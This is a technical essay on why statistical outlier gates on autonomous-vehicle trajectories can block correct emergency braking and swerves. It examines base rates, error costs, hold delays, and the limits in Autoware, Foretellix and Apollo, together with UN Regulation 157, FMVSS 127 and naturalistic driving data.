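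The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) notes that an unusual object far from the road is an anomaly but poses no challenge to the car. It also notes that high speed, low visibility and a sharp bend may each be within their normal range and still form a rare and difficult combination. According to the survey, there is no universal threshold for "rare", because what counts as rare depends on what the particular system can do and where it operates.

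### What an unusualness score leaves out

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between rarity in the scene and fault probability:

P(fault | x, c) = P(fault | c) × p(x | fault, c) / p(x | c)

By Bayes' rule, a rare command is evidence of a fault only if it makes up a larger share of faulty commands than of all commands in the scene. If 1% of all commands in a scene are swerves, and 1% of faulty commands are swerves too, then seeing a swerve does not change the probability of a fault.

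Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same rule against detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs to neural networks. They argue that knowing p(x) generally reveals nothing about the ratio that matters. In their example, ordinary data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1, and foreign data from one with mean 2 and SD 1. The best model of the ordinary data is centred at 0, but it treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although foreign values are far more likely at 2. If the centre is moved towards minus infinity, the model fits the data very badly but becomes an ideal detector, because suspicion then rises steadily as values increase. A better statistical model of normal driving may therefore be no better at finding faults.

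They also point out that a density changes with the choice of coordinates, while the ratio does not. Suppose engineers scored braking from 20 m/s by stopping distance instead of deceleration, and found a mean of 250 m and an SD of 100 m in ordinary driving. The emergency stop takes 28.6 m, so the same manoeuvre would have a z-score of −2.2 and pass a gate at 3 SD.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how often image classifiers are wrong on unfamiliar images. One network was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and on 80.4% after they doubled the brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images, and only those, would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught and miss every error on the ordinary images.

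They then simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, on 27 combinations of data sets and two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images showed categories that the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse on distorted images and on images altered to deceive the network. These percentages are for image classifiers and do not transfer to trajectories. But because the detector identified unfamiliar images perfectly, its errors can only come from the mismatch between unfamiliar images and misclassified ones, and better statistics would not reduce them.

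*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. One checks that the system is within its intended operating conditions, another detects unfamiliar data, and a third detects inputs on which the model is likely to fail. A z-score gate on trajectories resembles the second kind, although engineers usually want it to detect likely failures.

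Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that, even in theory, separating two sources of data and deciding when to withhold a prediction require different scores. The best score for separating the sources is the ratio of their densities, which ignores how harmful an error would be. The best rule for withholding a prediction, which dates back to Chow (1970), is to do so when the expected loss is too high. They also ranked fourteen methods on several such tasks, and some came near the top on one task and near the bottom on another.

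Their framework uses coverage, the share of inputs on which the model still gives an answer, to measure what is lost when inputs are rejected. This assumption suits a planner badly because coverage, like an overall false-alarm rate, would barely change if a gate blocked every emergency stop.

Engineers would also need to know how often faults produce each command, and they can't learn that from normal driving. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) observes that when a detector is built only from normal data, its false-alarm rate can be measured but its absolute detection rate can't, because nobody has a representative sample of what it should detect.

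Training a gate on artificial faults helps only if real faults resemble them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then classified bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. A gate trained on artificial phantom obstacles might similarly miss a steering fault.

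*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends that a requirement for a detector specify a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. Both rates are necessary, but they are not enough to work out how many of a gate's flags would be faults.

### Few faults among many flags

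That number also depends on how often faults occur. Suppose that a planner makes 10 million decisions, about 278 hours of driving at ten a second. Among them are 100 extreme commands that respond to real emergencies and 5 that result from faults, counting each episode once. The numbers are illustrative, and 100 emergencies is more than a car would normally meet in that time, but the result depends only on the ratio. If the gate flags all 105 commands, the share of its flags that are faults is

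5 / (100 + 5) = 4.8%

The gate flags every extreme fault and passes every ordinary decision, yet about 19 in 20 of its flags are correct emergency manoeuvres. A gate at 3 SD that also flagged 0.27% of ordinary decisions would raise about 27,000 more flags, and only one flag in 5,400 would be a fault. Raising the threshold removes the ordinary flags and increases the share of flags that are faults to 4.8%. No threshold can increase that share further if faulty and justified commands specify the same deceleration.

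*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for software that detects intrusions into computer networks. A small installation might produce a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and falsely flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Catching only 70% of the intrusions, at the lower false-alarm rate, still leaves 58% of alarms real, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the sensitivity.

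Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A planner gate has no officer and acts on every flag.

Laboratory tests can hide the effect because engineers usually inject many faults to get enough data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that faulty cases look the same at both base rates and so do correct ones. Suppose engineers test a fault classifier on extreme commands, half of them faulty, and it gives one command a 95% chance of being a fault, or odds of 19 to 1. On the road, where faults are 5 of every 105 extreme commands, the base odds of a fault are 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for that command fall to 0.95 to 1, a probability of 49%.

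### When blocking is worth the risk

How sure a gate should be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the fault probability, C_block the cost of blocking a correct manoeuvre and C_fault the cost of passing a wrong one. Count the two correct decisions as costing nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, and passing has an expected cost of p × C_fault. Blocking is cheaper when

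p × C_fault > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_fault)

If blocking a correct manoeuvre does ten times as much harm as passing a wrong one, the gate should block only when the probability of a fault exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. At 4.8%, it should let the command through. Blocking all 105 extreme commands would be worthwhile only if passing a wrong one did more than 20 times as much harm as blocking a correct one.

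Additional evidence can raise the probability of a fault, but it has to be strong. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 20 and need to reach 10 to 1, so the evidence must be 200 times as likely when the command is faulty as when it is justified. For example, if a separate sensor reports a clear road in 95% of faulty stops, it must do so in fewer than about one in 200 real emergencies. This is a demanding standard, but the sensor's reading at least concerns the road, unlike the size of the braking command.

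In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a genuine purchase costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it 20 dollars, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. For a 1,000-dollar purchase on which the bank would otherwise earn 2%, it should refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%. Outlier detection suits this task because a mistaken refusal does little harm, but blocking a car's correct emergency manoeuvre could injure or kill a pedestrian.

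The harm from a mistaken decision can also differ from case to case, as Elkan notes. In braking it rises with the z-score, so a z-score gate intervenes most readily where a mistaken intervention does the most harm. The deceleration needed to stop, v²/2d, rises as the remaining distance d shrinks. A justified request for 7 m/s² therefore comes with less time to spare than a justified request for 3 m/s², and blocking it does more harm.

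The fallback also affects how probable a fault must be to justify blocking. If the fallback brakes as hard as the planner asked, C_block is zero for a correct stop, so slight suspicion is enough. If the fallback does some harm when the planner is faulty, blocking has less benefit. With C_block = 10, C_fault = 1 and a harm of 0.5 from the fallback, the required probability rises from 91% to 95%.

### What a short wait costs

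Waiting for confirmation looks like a mild form of blocking. In the pedestrian example, the car travels at v = 20 m/s and needs all of the 28.6 m to stop at a = 7 m/s². If the gate holds the command for t seconds, the car covers a distance of v × t before it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt)) = √(2avt)

The second form holds because d is exactly v²/2a here.

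| Hold | Distance covered before braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 (the car stops just in time) |
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
| 0.3 s | 6 m | 9.2 m/s (33 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 11.8 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |

Impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, so the first tenth of a second adds the most speed. A hold of 0.3 seconds, or three planning cycles, turns a near miss into an impact at almost half the original speed. After a one-second hold, the car still has 70% of its kinetic energy when it hits the pedestrian. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, which would make every figure worse.

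The planner could make up for a short hold by braking harder afterwards. After a hold of 0.3 seconds, stopping in the remaining 22.6 m requires 8.9 m/s², which dry tyres can deliver. The limit of 9.8 m/s² allows a hold of about 0.4 seconds. But a request for 8.9 m/s² has a z-score of −11, which is more extreme than that of the first request, so a gate that rejected the first would also reject this one.

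A hold does no harm when there is distance to spare. If the pedestrian were 35 m away, the car could wait 0.3 seconds and still stop. A gate that used the distance could therefore hold the manoeuvre only when there was room to wait, but an SD threshold does not take distance into account.

Waiting also has a limited benefit, because a hold of 0.3 seconds filters out only faults that disappear within that time. A false braking command of 7 m/s² lasting 0.3 seconds would slow the car by 2.1 m/s. A short hold therefore removes only the mildest braking faults, and a persistent phantom obstacle still triggers braking after the delay. A hold is more useful for steering, because a false lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² for 0.3 seconds moves the car sideways by only 0.2 m but leaves it drifting at 1.5 m/s towards the next lane.

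### The case for gating extreme commands

A gate on extreme commands can still be justified, partly because extreme commands do more harm when they are wrong. Needless braking at 0.5 m/s² annoys passengers, but at 7 m/s² it can cause the rear-end collision described above, with a closing speed of 10.5 m/s. This greater harm raises C_fault and so lowers the fault probability at which blocking makes sense.

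Gating emergency braking would probably do more harm than good. A false stop harms someone only if a driver is following too closely to react, whereas blocking a necessary stop for a pedestrian leads to an impact every time. If a close follower is present in one false stop out of ten, the average harm from a false stop is a tenth of the harm from a rear-end collision. With one false stop for every 20 necessary ones, the gate would reduce total harm only if that average were more than 20 times the harm of hitting the pedestrian.

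The assumed ratio may also be wrong, since a badly faulty planner could issue extreme commands far more often than emergencies occur. To reach 91% in the example, the planner would have to issue 1,000 faulty extreme commands for every 100 justified ones, or 3.6 faulty commands an hour. Axelsson dismissed the equivalent case for computer networks, saying that an installation with so many intrusions would already have a serious problem. A car that slammed on its brakes without cause several times an hour would likewise need repair before a gate was added.

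For a raw neural planner under test, though, blocking unusual commands could be justified. In simulation, the checking layer in *SafetyNet* removed 92% of the neural planner's harsh braking. If all of that braking was needless, the share is above the 91% mark, and a gate based only on the size of the command could in principle have been right to block it. That assumption favours the gate, but the example shows that whether the gate helps depends on the planner. As a planner improves, faulty commands become rarer while emergencies stay as frequent, so the same gate changes from helpful to harmful without any change to its threshold.

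A sudden failure during a drive, such as a corrupted map, could also make faults common for a short time. It would be recognisable by rapid switches between braking, releasing the brakes and steering in opposite directions. In a real emergency stop, the planner's commands usually stay the same from one cycle to the next.

The most effective reply is to treat different kinds of extreme command differently. Suppose that each kind of manoeuvre produces 5 faulty extreme commands over the same period, but that the kinds differ in how often an extreme command is justified and how serious the errors are. All numbers are illustrative.

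| Extreme command | Justified | Faulty | Fault probability | C_block : C_fault | Block above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | 10 : 1 | 91% | Pass |
| Swerving | 10 | 5 | 33% | 1 : 1 | 50% | Pass |
| Accelerating | 2 | 5 | 71% | 1 : 10 | 9% | Block |

A strict limit on hard acceleration avoids most of the objection, because hard acceleration is rarely the only way out of danger and can do great damage when it is wrong. A wrong swerve can put the car into oncoming traffic, but a correct one may be the only escape when there is no room to stop, so small changes in the assumptions would reverse the decision on whether to block it. A strict limit is hardest to justify for braking, yet a symmetric threshold limits hard braking as tightly as hard acceleration.

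Some commands are wrong in every scene. Wilkinghoff and colleagues distinguish deviations that violate physical limits from those that are abnormal only in context, and they accept that a check without context may be preferable for physical violations because it is simpler. A trajectory that moves the car 5 m sideways in a tenth of a second is a fault whether or not a pedestrian is present, so blocking it can't prevent a correct manoeuvre.

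That reasoning supports limits based on physics, which can lie far outside anything in a driving log, but not a limit at 3 SD. Braking limits also need to be applied with some care. If a planner requests 12 m/s² of braking when a pedestrian steps out, the tyres cannot deliver it, but braking hard is still correct. Reducing the request to 9.8 m/s² keeps the car braking as hard as it can, while rejecting the whole trajectory might leave it not braking at all.

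## The limits written into software, patents and rules

The published checks described here reject trajectories that exceed fixed limits, not those that lie too many standard deviations from normal driving. Some limits are so wide that only corrupted data could exceed them. Others are set as if a car never needs to brake harder than about 5 m/s², but a correct emergency stop can exceed that. A patent application from the company SafeAI does use a statistical distance, but to measure sensor data, not the planner's output.

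### Autoware's planning validator

Autoware documents its limits more fully than the other systems here. The table gives some of its planning validator's default limits and what each would let through.

| Check | Default limit | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | ±9.8 m/s² | Braking as hard as dry tyres allow |
| Lateral acceleration | 9.8 m/s² | Cornering as hard as dry tyres allow |
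| Curvature | 2.0 per metre | A circle of 0.5 m radius |
| Steering angle | 1.414 rad | Wheels turned 81°, about twice what most cars can do |
| Steering rate | 10 rad/s | That full range, left to right, in 0.3 s |
| Gap between successive points | 100 m | Anything a road car could drive |
| Difference from the car's current speed | 100 m/s | Any plan a road car could follow |
| Lateral jerk | 7.0 m/s³ | Gentle changes in cornering force |

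The acceleration limits equal the acceleration due to gravity, which suggests they came from physics, though the manual doesn't explain how any of the numbers were derived. Most of the other limits would catch little besides a software fault that scrambled the trajectory. As with the physical limits described earlier, blocking such a trajectory cannot prevent a correct manoeuvre.

The lateral jerk limit is much tighter, and the manual's formula for it contains an error. For a car with speed v and longitudinal acceleration a, on a path of curvature κ, the sideways part of the jerk is

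v³ × dκ/ds + 3 × v × a × κ

where dκ/ds is the change of curvature per metre of path. The manual from Autoware prints the second term, the only one the check uses, as 3v²aκ. That expression has the units m²/s⁴ and is too large by a factor equal to the speed. For a car braking at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s, the correct term reaches the limit on a bend of 60 m radius, where the tyres would already be close to losing grip. The printed term reaches it at 1,200 m, on a bend most drivers would barely notice. It would even flag ordinary braking at 2 m/s² on a bend of 340 m radius. Engineers would probably have noticed so many flags in testing, so the slip may exist only in the manual, but the manual alone can't settle that.

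The emergency stop for the pedestrian passes the acceleration check but can still fail the length check. The validator requires a trajectory to be long enough for the car to stop at 5 m/s², less a margin of 2 m, which comes to 38 m from a speed of 20 m/s. A trajectory that brakes at 7 m/s² covers only 28.6 m. If it has a point for every tenth of a second, the points after the stop all lie in the same place and add no length. The check then flags the trajectory as too short, even though the car stops sooner than the check assumes. A planner can avoid the flag by extending the path beyond the stopping point with the speed set to zero.

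By default, the validator publishes an invalid trajectory unchanged and reports the error, so none of this changes what the car does. The Autoware manual describes two other responses inconsistently. In its introduction, option 1 stops publishing trajectories and option 2 publishes the last valid one. In the parameter table on the same page, option 1 publishes the last valid trajectory and option 2 does so with a soft stop. The introduction is probably left over from an earlier edition, which gives the introduction's list in both places and has a separate switch, on by default, that adds the soft stop to option 2.

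Option 2 leads to a soft stop by default in both editions. Option 1 is more troublesome, because an engineer relying on the introduction would expect the controller to receive nothing, but according to the table it receives the last valid plan. Only the code of the installed release shows which behaviour applies.

### The sideways-jump check and the soft stop

The trajectory-shift check, which has a sideways limit of half a metre, is the exception to the default. The current parameter table assigns it option 2. The earlier edition classed this check as "critical", but the software still published the trajectory unchanged when a critical check failed, so the stricter default is newer.

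The soft stop takes 200 m from 20 m/s only if the car brakes at the full 1 m/s² from the start. The manual also limits the jerk during the stop to 0.3 m/s³. At that rate, the car needs 3.3 seconds to reach 1 m/s² and about 233 m to stop. In the pedestrian example, it would have slowed only from 20 to 19.7 m/s when it reached the pedestrian.

A real swerve should seldom trigger this, because the check measures the shift near the car, where the old and new paths are still close together. A planner normally starts a swerve from the car's present position, which is almost on the old path, so the two paths differ only further ahead. At a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s², close to the limit of grip, the new path moves only 4 cm from the old one in a tenth of a second. It takes 0.35 seconds, or 7 m of travel at 20 m/s, to move half a metre away.

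The check is more likely to fire when the whole path moves at once, including the part beside the car. This happens if localisation suddenly places the car half a metre to one side, or if a rule-based planner shifts its entire reference path, as in the earlier example of leaving room for a parked van. A planner whose swerve starts from an old position estimate could also trigger it. The car would then return to the path that leads to the pedestrian, with the mildest braking in the system. Autoware's default is reasonable for ordinary jumps, since a slow stop gives following drivers time to react, but it depends on the previous plan still being safe.

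### Checks that assume 5 m/s² is enough

Autoware is also building a stricter gate. In its generator-selector design, several planners propose trajectories and a selector checks them all and picks one. According to Autoware's *Trajectory Selector*, the selector gathers candidates from learned and backup planners every 100 milliseconds and removes any that fails even one enforced filter.

One of those filters, documented in Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter*, removes candidates that brake harder than 5 m/s², go faster than 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) or steer faster than 0.3 rad/s. It is meant to drop paths that are physically impossible or obviously risky, but a car can brake nearly twice as hard on a dry road. At 16.7 m/s, a car needs 27.9 m to stop at 5 m/s² and 19.9 m at 7 m/s². If a pedestrian appears between those distances, the filter would remove the plans that could stop in time by braking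 at up to 7 m/s². If the pedestrian is 20 m away, a car braking at the 5 m/s² limit would hit them at 8.9 m/s.

A companion collision check removes candidates with less than 2 seconds to a predicted collision. With both filters enabled, the collision check would reject a plan that brakes too gently, and the vehicle-limit check would reject one that brakes hard enough to avoid the crash. Takagi's code change, *chore(trajectory_validator): remove a trajectory_validator plugin*, deletes the collision filter from the validator package and keeps the vehicle-limit filter in the build, so the remaining filter can reject a plan for braking too hard but not for leading to a collision.

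For now this is a design problem rather than a road hazard. The documented list of active filters is empty by default, and Autoware 2.0.0 does not launch the selector, according to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*. The software sends the learned planner's first candidate to the older validator, so there is no second candidate to try. The planned backup planner, which follows the lane's centre line, does not run either.

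Autoware also checks the controller, after the planner, with its *Control Validator*. This calculates lateral jerk from speed and steering rate, assuming constant speed, so it catches abrupt swerves that the planning check misses. Its limit is 10 m/s³. If the car dodged the pedestrian by moving 2 m sideways within the 28.6 m available, with its sideways acceleration following one smooth wave, that acceleration would peak at 6.1 m/s², which dry tyres can deliver. The jerk would peak at 27 m/s³, almost three times the limit, so the check would flag a correct swerve.

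The same module estimates whether the car will overrun its planned stopping point, assuming it brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. Stopping from 20 m/s would then take 44 m, so the module would predict that the emergency stop will overrun by 15 m and report an error to the diagnostics system. It doesn't alter the command, so the effect depends on what the vehicle's builder has connected to those reports. According to the manual, its list of features does not always match the latest code.

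Foretellix's *Kinematic Behavior Monitoring*, part of a tool for testing driving systems, uses two sets of limits. The specification set represents the carmaker's own limits and allows 5 m/s² of braking, 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ of jerk. The physical set allows 10 m/s² of both braking and lateral acceleration, with jerk of up to 50 m/s³ lengthwise and 35 m/s³ sideways. Values beyond the physical limits suggest unrealistic data. A stop at 7 m/s² would break the specification but stay within the physical limits. The tool raises a warning once the values return to their normal range, and an engineer then investigates. A tight limit suits this purpose because the warning doesn't delay braking.

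The jerk limit would do more harm than the braking limit if a gate enforced it. Uber's test cars also had a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, along with a braking limit of 7 m/s². At that jerk limit, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². By then the car has covered 25.7 m of the 28.6 m to the pedestrian and is still moving at 15.1 m/s. It hits the pedestrian at about 13.7 m/s (49 km/h), even though the plan never exceeds the braking limit.

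### Limits inside the planner

Software can also place the limit inside the planner. *Planning Piecewise Jerk Nonlinear Speed Optimizer Introduction* describes how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, treats speed planning as an optimisation problem with bounds on speed, acceleration and jerk. The optimiser cannot choose a stop that needs harder braking than the bound allows. If it must also stop before a pedestrian and only harder braking would achieve that, the problem has no solution and the planner needs a fallback. The bound then has the same effect as a gate, but a log of the gate's rejections would be empty.

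*WATO Trajectory Planner*, from the student team WATonomous, describes a speed limit of √(2ad) at each point of the path, where a is the braking limit and d the distance to the nearest obstacle. The limit is meant to ensure that the car can always stop in time, and it works for an obstacle that is visible from far away. But if a pedestrian stepped out 28.6 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, and a were 5 m/s², the formula would allow only 16.9 m/s, so the car would already be over the limit.

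A limit on speeding up is easier to defend inside the planner. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, caps acceleration at 1.6 m/s² from standstill and 0.6 m/s² at 40 m/s, according to *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*. It lowers the cap further in turns so that the car doesn't accelerate when it stops detecting the vehicle ahead.

### Where standard deviations do appear

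One of Autoware's checks uses a standard deviation (SD) to measure uncertainty in the car's estimated position, rather than how rare a manoeuvre is. *Lane Departure Checker* describes a module that computes this SD along and across the car, then enlarges the car's outline accordingly before testing whether it stays in the lane. Greater uncertainty produces a larger outline and an earlier warning.

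Autoware's *Planning Evaluator* publishes the mean, minimum and maximum jerk of each trajectory, which an engineer could collect over many drives to set a statistical limit. However, the validator's documented parameters are constants, and none of them takes a mean or an SD. Motional's comfort ranges do come from recorded driving, but they are used to score a planner after a test and do not block any manoeuvres.

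These documents show what a developer intended and what the software does with its default settings. Companies that build on Autoware can change every limit and response. The manuals also contain no counts of how often a check fires. Anyone who runs Autoware could collect them, but the validator suppresses its errors while a person is driving and writes only debug logs, so an engineer who counted diagnostic errors in manually driven kilometres would find no false alarms. Waymo and NVIDIA describe checking layers without publishing their limits, which can't be inferred from the open-source numbers.

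### The SafeAI patent application

In *Techniques for Considering Uncertainty in Use of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Halder (2019) claims a safety method for autonomous vehicles and machines, including earth-moving equipment. A neural network makes a prediction from a sensor reading, such as a camera image. A controller computes how similar that reading is to the network's training data, using the Mahalanobis distance (the z-score extended to several variables) or a related measure. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the controller does not use the prediction.

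The method addresses a real weakness, since networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar data, but it can also discard correct detections before they reach the planner. For example, a network might correctly recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, but the distance score could be high because the training data contained few such images. If the controller discards the prediction and nothing else detects the pedestrian, the planner holds its speed. A z-score gate on the trajectory would then pass it, because holding speed is normal driving, with z = 0.

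The claims require only that the controller not use the discarded prediction, so the outcome depends on what replaces it. The car would slow down if it treated the area as occupied, but not if it treated it as empty. Halder also claims a further step, in which the system adds the unusual reading to the training data and retrains the network. That could make similar scenes familiar in future, which would help later pedestrians in costume but not the first. The application sets out what Halder wants to protect and is not evidence that SafeAI or anyone else has installed the method.

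### Emergency manoeuvres in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added automated lane changes.

The regulation defines an emergency by the situation. A collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the crash, and any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The system must then brake as hard as the car can if necessary, may also steer to avoid the obstacle, and must continue the manoeuvre until the risk has gone or the driver has switched the system off. In a separate minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a halt when, for example, the driver fails to take over, the system should aim to brake at no more than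 4 m/s².

The 5 m/s² figure therefore marks the point above which the system must brake for an emergency, whereas a gate's threshold marks the point above which a plan is rejected. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 28.6 m behind a stationary vehicle, needs to brake at 7 m/s², so the regulation classes the situation as an emergency and requires the system to brake. A gate that rejected every plan above 5 m/s² would block the manoeuvres that the regulation requires. The manuals of Autoware and Foretellix set the same figure without citing the regulation, and it may simply be a convenient round number for hard braking.

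The regulation also puts a number on how much time a system has. When another car cuts in at a lower speed, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The first term is the gap that the car uses up while it sheds the speed difference at 6 m/s², expressed as a time to collision. The second leaves 0.35 seconds for everything that happens before full braking. With a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. A gate that waited for three planning cycles to confirm a hard-braking plan would use 0.3 of the 0.35 seconds, leaving 0.05 for the sensors, the software and the brakes.

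### US rules on emergency braking

In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. The standard includes tests for both missed and unnecessary braking. On a test track, the car has to avoid hitting a stationary or slower vehicle and a dummy pedestrian. In two further tests, it has to avoid braking hard when nothing is in its way. It travels at 80 km/h, over a steel plate of the sort that covers a trench in the road in one test and between two parked cars in the other. In both, the automatic system may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 2.5 m/s², to any braking by the driver.

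A z-score gate could easily pass the tests for needless braking if they were the only tests. In the running example, a gate at 3 SD blocks any braking harder than 2.4 m/s². If its fallback were to hold speed, the car would never brake harder than the tests allow over the steel plate or between the parked cars, whatever the radar reported. The same car would drive into the dummy pedestrian. Because the standard contains both sets of tests, a manufacturer can meet it only with a system that tells these situations apart.

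Two track scenarios cannot show how often a car brakes needlessly in traffic, so a pass is weak evidence that it rarely does. The standard also covers only how the car moves, so a car can pass with one gate, several or none.

NHTSA's June 2026 update to the federal standards ends the brake pedal requirement for vehicles with automated driving systems, and the agency will establish procedures to test how such vehicles brake, according to Chemello (2026) in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous*. Without a pedal, the tester needs another way to command a full stop. If the command goes through the driving software, the test will cover both the brakes and any gate the command passes through.

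The existing US brake standard for passenger cars requires a stop from 100 km/h within 70 m, which takes an average deceleration of at least 5.5 m/s². A car whose gate capped braking at 5 m/s² would need 77 m and fail, however good its brakes were.

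## What recorded driving shows about rare manoeuvres

Several published limits cap braking at 5 m/s². Logs of everyday driving show roughly how often drivers brake hard and how quickly the frequency falls at more extreme values.

### How often drivers brake hard

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, counted hard-braking events on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia, using wheel speeds from cars connected to Google's Android Auto. On local and arterial roads, drivers braked hard 0.02 to 0.03 times per mile, or once every 54 to 80 km. On motorway-type roads the rate was 0.003 per mile, or once every 540 km. The paper does not give the deceleration that counts as hard, so these rates can't be used to calculate how often a particular limit would cause false alarms.

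That threshold matters, and it varies between studies. *Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use and Hard Braking Events in Older Drivers* uses 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². *Naturalistic rapid deceleration data* uses 0.75 g, or 7.35 m/s², slightly more than the 7 m/s² stop for the pedestrian. That study recorded 182 drivers aged 75 to 94 on the outskirts of Sydney for up to a year and found 473 events, or 2.6 per driver.

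With the illustrative SD of 0.8 m/s², the normal distribution predicted one such stop in more than a billion years of driving. The Sydney count probably includes some false events, because a single reading above the threshold counted as an event and the device took 32 readings a second. Even if nine in ten were false, the normal distribution would still underestimate the rate by a factor of hundreds of millions.

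Drivers also brake hard far more often than they crash. In the figures from Li, Shahane and colleagues, they braked hard between about 300 and 4,300 times for every police-reported crash, depending on the state and type of road. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes. If the regression uses natural logarithms, ten times as much hard braking went with 70% more crashes in Virginia but only 5% more in California. The regression compares road segments rather than individual braking events. On a segment where two busy freeways meet near San Francisco, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway. Hard braking there is a sign of a dangerous merge, and blocking it would not make the merge safer.

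### The shape of the tails

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often vehicles accelerate or brake unexpectedly. The study trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead from the previous 2.4 seconds. The network outputs a mean and an SD, which are used to calculate a z-score for each recorded acceleration relative to its situation, similar to the scene-based score described earlier. The recordings came from human drivers in Germany, China and the United States, from Waymo's cars, and from several cars on adaptive cruise control.

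Z-scores beyond 5 turned out to be about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts, averaged over the data sets. Chen and colleagues fitted the tails with

P(|z| > x) = (1 + x/a)^(1/k)

where a sets the scale and a more negative k means a heavier tail. For Waymo's cars a was 4.1 and k was −0.23.

The factor of 71,000 overstates how heavy the tails are, because some of the network's SDs are too small. For Waymo the factor was 115,574, which would put 6.6% of values beyond 5 SD, but Chebyshev's inequality allows at most 4% if the SD is right. The fitted curve puts 3.1% there, and its SD is 2.1 times the network's, so the network underestimated the spread by about half.

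The tails remain heavy after correcting for this. In the Waymo curve, 0.42% of values still lie beyond 5 times its own SD. The figure is 0.41% at one of the German motorway sites, where the network's SDs were nearly right. At ten decisions a second, a gate at 5 SD would flag about 150 decisions an hour. It would flag 31 an hour if the values followed a Laplace distribution, and one every 48 hours if they followed a normal distribution. A gate at 3 SD would flag about 660 an hour.

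The fitted k is below −0.5 for a few data sets, including the urban driving set Argoverse 2. A curve with such a k has infinite variance, so the SD that engineers compute from a log would keep growing as the log gets longer, and a limit at 3 SD would grow with it. Tyre grip limits real accelerations, so the curve must stop fitting at some point, but that point may be far beyond the thresholds a gate would use.

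These z-scores are a limited guide to emergencies for two reasons. First, acceleration changes little in 0.2 seconds, so a value 5 SD from the prediction may be a modest jolt rather than an emergency stop. Second, for automated cars, the network received data only on the motion of the car and the vehicle ahead, so a correct stop for a pedestrian would count as unexplained.

Chen and colleagues also tested the heavy tails in a traffic simulation. Simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles when deviations were normally distributed, but 3.1 crashes per million miles when deviations followed the power law. The real rate is about 2 per million miles. This agreement suggests that the heavy tails are a real part of driving and not only measurement noise.

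Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model*, found that lengthwise and sideways acceleration in naturalistic driving both roughly follow a Pareto distribution, another power law. Plotted against each other, the two formed a four-sided shape rather than a circle, which suggests that drivers seldom brake and corner hard at once.

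A gate that uses the Mahalanobis distance has an elliptical limit. Suppose for simplicity that longitudinal and lateral acceleration follow independent Laplace distributions with the same SD. Braking at 4 SD in a straight line and braking at 2.8 SD while cornering at 2.8 SD are then equally distant from the mean, but the combination is about ten times rarer. An elliptical limit is therefore stricter on a straight emergency stop than its rarity justifies.

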